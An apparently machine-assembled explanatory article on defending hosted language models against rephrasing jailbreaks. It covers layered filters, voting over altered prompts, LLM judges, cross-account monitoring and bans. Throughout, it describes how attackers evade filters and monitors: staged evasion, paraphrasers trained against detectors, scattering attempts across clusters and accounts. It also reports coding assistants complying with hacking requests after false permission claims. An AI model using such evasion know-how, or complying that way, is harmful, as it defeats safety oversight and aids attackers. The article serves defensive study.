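The fall in cost is beyond doubt, but the evidence for better security is weaker. If the final design were no more secure than the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the protected model, some of the questions and the rewards between tests. The clearest security gain came from judging requests and answers together, since all three designs that do this had less than half the oldest design's rate of serious jailbreaks.

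The often-quoted drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% compares the final design with the system Anthropic described in 2025. The later version of that system used in these tests had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement in these tests was much smaller.

### Getting past one stage

A request reworded to get past one filter may still be caught by the next. *GuardrailAgent* compares each request with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks, then checks the ones that pass against summaries of attack methods from 30 research papers. In a test of the system, GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds each.

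| Stage | Reworded jailbreaks that got past |
|---|---|
| Comparison with stored jailbreaks | 232 (16.1%) |
| Check against known methods as well | 48 (3.3%) |
| The target model's refusal training as well | 20 (1.4%) |

Before rewording, 6.9% of the jailbreaks had passed both checks and 4.9% had produced a harmful answer. Rewording seemed to make the attack less effective, but the program reworded each prompt only until it no longer closely resembled the stored jailbreaks. It didn't test whether the prompt passed the next check or still worked on the model. An attacker who selected prompts that met all three conditions would probably do better. One who sent both the original and the reworded versions would be very unlikely to do worse than with the originals alone.

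This defence is also expensive. A request that passes through every stage takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.009 to check, so fully checking 10 million requests a day would cost about $90,000. The system also wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 160,000 of every 10 million harmless requests.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, show that attackers can defeat a layered system by dealing with its safeguards in stages. Their advice to companies follows from this:

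- Don't reveal which safeguard blocked a request. An attacker who knows can concentrate on that one.
- Make a filter's block look like the model's own refusal, for instance by having the model write both.
- Run every stage even after one has flagged the request. Otherwise a quick refusal suggests that an early filter was responsible.
- Keep the filters private, and make them different from any model an attacker could practise on. Training them on private data helps.

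Running the remaining stages on blocked requests should take little extra computation if the service blocks few requests. A cascade can still reveal which requests were escalated, because the second stage may make them take longer. McKenzie and colleagues regard attacks developed on a substitute system as harder to prevent than attacks that rely on knowing which stage blocked a request.

### Training a paraphraser against several detectors

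An attacker can also optimise against several filters at once. Nasr and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded even against combined filters, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The fullest recent demonstration with paraphrases concerns a different kind of filter, meant to detect machine-written text. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a small Qwen model to paraphrase 10,000 machine-written texts. They rewarded it mainly for lowering a weighted average of two detectors' scores, and a little for preserving the meaning. The model then paraphrased 14,656 new texts, once each, without access to the detectors.

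Every detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. The two detectors used to train the paraphraser each caught 0.2% of its paraphrases. Two others that were not used in training caught 0.2% and 8.9%. The average detection rate across all four was 2.4%.

Some of the four detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, while others use a language model to measure how predictable the words are. The paraphraser evaded nearly all of them, which suggests that different methods can depend on the same features of a text. A company that adds a filter because its design is unfamiliar to attackers may therefore gain less than it expects.

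Safety filters should be harder to fool in this way than detectors of machine writing. Those detectors look for traces of style, which a paraphrase can remove without changing the meaning, whereas an attacker has to keep the harmful request that a safety filter looks for. The reward in this experiment also favoured evasion over meaning by ten to one, and an attacker seeking a usable answer would have to give meaning much more weight.

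### Voting over altered copies

A company can create something like an ensemble from a single model by altering the request several times and voting on the results. *SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a well-known version, which works as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the request, and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the answers.
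3. Have a classifier judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

The idea suited the attacks of the time, many of which added a machine-generated string of gibberish to a request. Changing a few characters could often stop such a string from working while leaving the request readable.

Let *α* be the chance that one altered copy leads to a refusal. If *N* is odd and the copies are independent, the defence succeeds with probability

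sum over *k* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N* of C(*N*, *k*) × *α*^*k* × (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *k*)

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies from *N*.

| Chance that one copy leads to a refusal | 1 copy | 5 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 25% |

Voting over more altered copies of a prompt makes the more likely outcome even more likely. This strengthens the defence if most copies lead to refusals, but weakens it if most still get a harmful answer. With a fluent paraphrase, most copies will probably still get a harmful answer, because changing a few characters seldom hides the meaning of an ordinary sentence.

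*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that the original guarantee assumes an attack string always stops working once at least *k* of its characters have changed, for some fixed *k*. A paraphrased request may contain no such string, so this kind of guarantee has little relevance to rephrasing attacks.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a more general result, which also covers defences that paraphrase the copies. With a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, the share of copies that lead to refusals exceeds

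*α* − √[log(1/*ε*) / (2*N*)]

For *α* = 0.7 and *ε* = 0.05, this formula requires 38 copies to guarantee a majority of refusals, but the exact binomial calculation shows that about 15 are enough. Either way, the company pays to run its model on every copy, and the result still depends on *α*, which the attacker tries to lower.

Using new random copies for each request also gives the attacker another chance with every attempt. If the defence uses 11 copies and stops the attack 92% of the time, an attacker who keeps sending the same text has a 95% chance of getting through within about 37 attempts.

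Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a small version with four copies and 10% of the characters swapped. It reduced the success rate of their fluent attack from 74% to 65%, but refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose from 8% to 20%.

Paraphrasing the input is a more natural defence against fluent attacks than scrambling its characters. Panda and Rai's neutral rewriting worked well against requests in different tones, but those requests were not written to survive it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who prepared for paraphrasing. The attacker hides instructions in a document and adds a short string that makes a search system retrieve the document for a chosen question.

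When the defender paraphrased the user's question before searching, the system's retrieval rate for the planted document fell by less than 10% on most test collections. The attacker then optimised the string against several paraphrases at once, which fully restored the attack and in some cases made it more effective than before.

The experiment differs from a rephrasing attack because the defender rewrote an innocent user's question, not the attacker's text. But an attacker whose own request will be paraphrased can use the same countermeasure. They can generate likely paraphrases in private and keep a wording whose paraphrases also tend to work. A defender's random choice of words gives little protection if the attacker can sample similar paraphrases.

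### Asking a model to judge the request

Another defence uses a language model to judge whether a request is dangerous before the main model answers it. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, built one to stop the character noise used in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The evaluator model explains its reasoning, then answers yes if the request seems dangerous or looks like an attempt to trick the main model.

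The system runs the same yes-or-no question 5 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator and 25 times with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each yes adds 2 points, each no subtracts 1, and a positive total blocks the request. Two yes votes out of five are therefore enough to block it, since 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1. The rule is stricter than a majority vote but more lenient than blocking on any yes.

Both evaluators blocked all 1,045 successful attacks that Hughes and colleagues had published. Armstrong and colleagues also repeated the original attack on Llama 3 8B and randomly selected 1,000 successful prompts. The Claude evaluator blocked 99.9% of these. The Llama evaluator blocked 99.8%, even though the same model had answered these prompts when acting as the chatbot.

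From these results, Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the defence would make the attack about 500 times harder. If the evaluator blocks 99.8% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, *p* falls by a factor of 500 (1/0.002). The estimate is uncertain because it depends on two missed prompts out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the share blocked runs from 99.28% to 99.98%, which corresponds to a factor between about 140 and 5,000.

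It also assumes that the missed prompts are spread evenly across requests. If the evaluator consistently misses prompts for a few requests, attacking those may be hardly any harder than before. Repeating the question reduces the effect of random variation in the evaluator's answers, but one model can make the same mistake in all 25 votes.

The false-positive rate is uncertain too. The Claude evaluator blocked none of 250 ordinary requests and the Llama evaluator blocked one. By the 3/*N* rule used for failed attacks, the Claude evaluator's true rate is probably below 1.2%. At 1.2%, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would block 120,000 of them.

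The larger problem with applying these results to rephrasing attacks is that random capitals and scrambled letters are themselves suspicious, and the evaluator is instructed to look for tricks. A fluent paraphrase would not have those signs. The Llama evaluator missed 2 of the 159 harmful requests in plain English, a higher rate than for the noisy versions. The noisy prompts were also generated without feedback from the evaluator, so the experiment does not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who kept rewording a request until both the evaluator and the main model accepted it.

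## Watching for attacks across many requests

Most filters judge each request alone, so an attacker's thousandth attempt gets no more scrutiny than the first, even if every earlier attempt failed. A company can do better by keeping a record of blocked requests, because the many attempts that make a rephrasing attack likely to succeed also make it conspicuous. When *p* is 0.001, an attacker fails 999 times on average before the first success, and hardly any honest user is blocked that often.

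Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Researchers often call such a defence "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier requests. It works only on failed attempts that raise a flag. An attempt also fails when the rewording loses the meaning of the original request and gets a harmless answer, but nothing marks it as part of an attack.

### From a flag to a ban

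A monitor of this kind works in four steps:

1. It logs every request that the filter flags, with the score, the time and the account. Scores just below the threshold are worth keeping too, because several mildly suspicious requests can add up to good evidence.
2. It groups requests that resemble one another.
3. It scores each account, or each group of requests, on the flags it has collected.
4. If the score is high enough, the company slows the account down, reviews it or bans it.

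For the second step, an embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine,

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor that adds each new request to the group whose average it most resembles, provided the similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise the request starts a new group. When a group reaches five members, a second language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they amount to an attack. If they do, the monitor blocks every later request that falls into the group. It can therefore stop the one rewording that finally fools the filter,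 because that rewording resembles the failed ones before it.

The score in the third step should not fall, as an average would, when an attacker mixes harmless requests in with the attempts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid this by adding up only the highest suspicion scores in a group and ordering a closer look if the total passes a threshold.

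The company can respond with measures much milder than a ban. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has its Astra model refuse a broader range of requests and its monitors consider more context. A company could also make an account wait after each blocked request, starting at one minute and doubling the wait each time. An honest user who is blocked once would wait one minute, while an account that keeps attacking would need eight and a half hours to make ten attempts.

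### What a ban costs the attacker

Suppose that *p* is 0.001, that the filter blocks every failed attempt, and that the company bans an account after 10 blocked attempts. By the repeated-attempt formula, the chance that an account succeeds before the ban is

1 − 0.999^10 = 0.00996, or about 1%

The attacker therefore needs about 100 accounts to expect one success, and about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one. The hacker Trim reported paying $4 for access to Claude. At that price, 300 accounts would cost $1,200.

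By comparison, suppose an honest heavy user sends 50 requests a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them. Over 30 days, that person sends 1,500 requests and gets 0.75 flags on average. If the flags fall at random, the chance of getting ten or more in that time is about 1 in 130 million. The count has to reset each month, because otherwise the same person would reach ten flags after about 400 days.

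The table shows how the choice of threshold separates the two, for a service with 200,000 such users.

| Flags in a month that lead to a ban | Chance that an attacking account succeeds first | Accounts per expected success | Honest users banned each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 334 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 200 | 210 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100 | about one in 50 years |
| 30 | 3.0% | 34 | practically none |

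A threshold of three would ban thousands of honest people a month. Raising it from five to ten halves the number of accounts the attacker needs, but almost eliminates wrongful bans.

In practice, however, some users are more likely to be flagged than others. Anthropic's chemical-weapons filters blocked 3.4% of users' ordinary chemistry questions, and at that rate someone who asked 50 a day would get about ten flags in six days. A company that banned users automatically would therefore ban its chemists first. It could instead have a person check each case, or verify who its specialist users are. The Next Web reports that access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, depends on identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations. Verification also makes it harder for an attacker to replace a banned account.

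A banned attacker keeps what they have learned and can use it from a new account. In the simple model of search, an attacker who sees the filter's scores needs about 30 attempts, which would use up only three accounts at ten attempts per account. An attacker who can't see the scores needs 31,600 attempts, which would use up 3,160 accounts. Bans are therefore much more effective when the company also hides its scores.

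### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack had beaten two leading filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Beating each filter cost a few hundred dollars and took more than 600,000 queries, sent from accounts that were exempt from bans.

That exemption greatly affects the cost of an attack. The attack on Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. If the filters had flagged even one query in ten, and each account had been banned after ten flags, the attacker would have needed 6,600 accounts. At $4 each, they would have cost $26,400, or 80 times as much as the queries.

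UK AISI argues that better filters alone may not stop such an attack, because the attack is a general search method that can adapt to a new filter. It recommends that companies analyse traffic in batches and avoid relying on any one safeguard. It says repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban, and counts this as an example of the monitoring it recommends.

Both companies saw the results before publication. They developed measures against this particular attack and are still testing them with the institute, which gives no figures on how well they work. The institute has withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the method. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, so a newcomer would need more resources than the low cost of the queries suggests.

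### Detecting runs of similar queries

The idea of watching for similar queries comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers probe with many slightly altered copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each user's queries and measures how close each new query is to the most similar earlier ones. If a new query is too close, the company can block the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag only 0.1% of ordinary images.

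This detector cleared its memory after each detection. According to *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), it therefore caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, a weakness that a persistent attacker with several accounts could exploit. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) recounts that the Blacklight detector compared queries from all users at once and reduced the success rate of the best attacks of the time to as low as 0%.

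*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng and Hooda, 2023) later overturned this result. It introduced attacks that first determine how a detector measures similarity, then keep their queries different enough to avoid detection. These attacks raised success rates against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Similarity between queries is also an imperfect sign of an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which look nearly identical but are harmless. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attackers to comparing queries one pair at a time.

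Both problems are worse with text, because an attacker can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, and thousands of honest users may ask the same homework question in one evening. For this reason, the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested has a language model read each group before the monitor blocks anything.

The tests used 35 harmful requests and two automated attacks. One was a version of the institute's own attack, and the other was PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising a text to get a request past another. The table gives the share of requests that each attack eventually got past the defence.

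| Attack | Filter alone | Filter with grouping | Grouping, after the attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's attack | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

Grouping worked extremely well against attackers who didn't expect it. The last column covers attackers who adapted, either by keeping their attempts so unlike one another that no group grew large enough for review, or by getting the second model to judge the groups harmless. For the first adaptation, the attacker was assumed to know the monitor's embedding model, but the attack still succeeded on at least 89% of requests when the attacker practised with a different one.

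In a third adaptation, the attacker tried to make the defence too annoying to keep. With 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, the attacker made the monitor block groups of ordinary requests, raising its false-positive rate by 5.2 percentage points. Even without an attack, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, 3.5% is 350,000 wrongful blocks.

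These results fairly test grouping but not batch-level monitoring as a whole, because the monitor had no information about accounts and could not ban anyone. PAIR had up to 9,600 queries for each harmful request. If the filter had blocked every query and each account were banned after ten blocks, the attacker would have needed 960 accounts. Sabolić and colleagues did not test how well the adapted attacks would work under such bans. They also counted a request as broken once the defence let it through, without checking whether a model would have answered it usefully.

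### Following an attacker between accounts

An attacker with many accounts can keep each one below the ban threshold. The monitor by Brown and colleagues addresses this by grouping conversations across all accounts. They designed it for a different threat, in which an attacker splits a cyberattack into small, innocent-looking tasks and gives each one to a different account.

In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of these attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The gain is useful but modest, and it shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows. On a real service, misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100.

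In two months of testing, six people who could see the monitor's scores and groups made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. Those who used ordinary jailbreaks tended to reuse variants of the same text after switching accounts. The more related text the monitor had collected from other conversations, the more often it flagged their requests. Similar rewordings can therefore link a new account to an old one, even when the new account has no record of attacks.

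The testers also found that changing file names and vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers had the monitor check each request against several related groups. The testers found too that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers reduced these by removing duplicates and keeping the most suspicious evidence.

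If the company cannot tell which accounts belong together, the evidence is harder to interpret. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the same stream of requests can come from one group pooling the answers or from several independent users. This ambiguity is a severe problem when every request looks harmless, as in a cyberattack split into separate requests. It should be a smaller problem for rephrasing attacks, because each attempt contains the whole forbidden request.

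### Private practice, privacy and slow review

Monitoring covers only the requests that reach the company, so it misses any practice an attacker does on an open model. In the earlier example of transfer, private practice cut the live attempts needed from about 3,000 to 150. If the company bans each account after ten blocked requests, the attacker needs about 15 accounts instead of 300.

Some attackers can avoid the live service by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves, where its maker cannot monitor how they use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any filter, and that the maker can't fix a weakness in a copy it no longer hosts. Monitoring can therefore protect only the capabilities that hosted models have and open-weight models lack.

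Watching for patterns across accounts also means storing everyone's requests, though nearly all users have done nothing wrong. Clio, an Anthropic tool, reduces the intrusion by grouping millions of conversations by features such as a short summary, so analysts can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. But a ban requires tracing a suspicious group back to particular accounts, which gives up some of that privacy. Sabolić and colleagues built a monitor on the same principle. It completely stopped the ordinary form of the institute's attack, but let through 94% of requests once the attacker spread the attempts out.

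Human review is slow as well as intrusive. If a filter flags 0.05% of 10 million harmless requests a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, checking all 5,000 takes 250 hours, a full day's work for about 31 people. In the earlier example, reviewing only accounts with at least three flags in a month would leave about 270 accounts a day, which five people could handle.

Even five quick reviewers may respond too late. Software that sends one attempt a second makes 3,000 in 50 minutes, and the attacker keeps the answer even if the account is banned afterwards. Brown and colleagues argue that a monitor has to work as requests arrive. Their monitor saves time by comparing each new conversation with the average of each group instead of with every earlier conversation. If a million conversations formed 10,000 groups, this would mean 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The monitor added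 almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because it seldom needed the slower model that reads several conversations together.

A late ban still has some value. An attacker who needs a long series of answers for a weapons project may lose access halfway through, and the company can train its filter on the rewordings in the logged requests.

### How common high-volume rewording is

An attacker has little reason to send thousands of rewordings if a simpler method works, and simpler methods work against many systems. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second model required more than seven hours and a new method. The institute later jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours.

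Protection also varies by subject within a single model. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to break them ranged from half an hour to five hours.

These figures measure expert effort, not the number of attempts or flags, so we can't tell from them how often a ban would have interrupted the work. Seven hours at one attempt a minute would be 420 attempts. If the filter blocked them all and each account was banned after ten blocked attempts, the attacker would use up 42 accounts. That would be a nuisance for a person working by hand but a minor obstacle for an organised group.

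The cost of finding a jailbreak varies even more than the time it takes. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques into several hundred thousand prompts, and estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak this way. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The test found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimate for those models was more than $14,000. If one company bans an attacker, they can move to a cheaper target, although trying several models also creates more chances for someone to notice.

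Evidence from real attackers is consistent with this. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed prompt logs that criminals and other suspicious users had left on machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the equipment or were in an authorised security contest, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

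The closest case to rewording in the logs was a hacking toolkit whose operators wrote their instructions with neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones. They chose the wording in advance, and nothing in the account suggests that software generated thousands of versions and kept the ones that passed. Another attacker argued at length with a model that refused to help, then switched to an uncensored one, which complied.

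The logs are not a representative sample. They come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and they concern hacking and fraud, where filters are generally weaker than for biological weapons. A program that sent rewordings directly to a model might not leave this kind of log at all. So the logs suggest that high-volume rewording is uncommon among ordinary cybercriminals, but they provide little evidence about skilled attackers who target the best-protected subjects. Those attackers have the most reason to try high-volume rewording, and they will have more reason as companies block easier methods.

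The same logs also show a limit of counting flags. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted the hacking toolkit, whose operators had split each campaign among more than a dozen narrowly specialised agents. A monitor that counted blocked requests would have found almost none.
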